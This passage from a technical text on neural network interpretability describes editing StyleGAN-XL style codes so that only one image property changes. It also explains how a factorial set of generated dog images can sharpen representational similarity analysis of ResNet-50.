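A researcher can also avoid the linking network by changing the style code so that only the ears change, generating the picture and recording which units respond. In the example with the correlated fur, this would correctly show that the ear unit responds to ears and not to fur. The test still depends on finding directions in W that change one property at a time, but the researcher can check that with the segmentation model. Repeating the test with a second generator, or with hand-edited photographs, would show whether the result depends on StyleGAN-XL.

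Such edits can also improve RSA. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), a later paper by the Bristol team behind the pixel experiments, recommends manipulating images in theoretically motivated ways. For one dog breed, one could generate every combination of four ear lengths, four fur colours and four poses, so that no property predicts another. The 64 pictures form 2,016 pairs, of which 96 differ only in ear length. If distances in R rise with distances in W across those 96 pairs, both spaces represent ear length in a graded way. The final layer's weights and the predicted labels for the edited pictures would then show whether ResNet-50 uses ear length to identify the breed.
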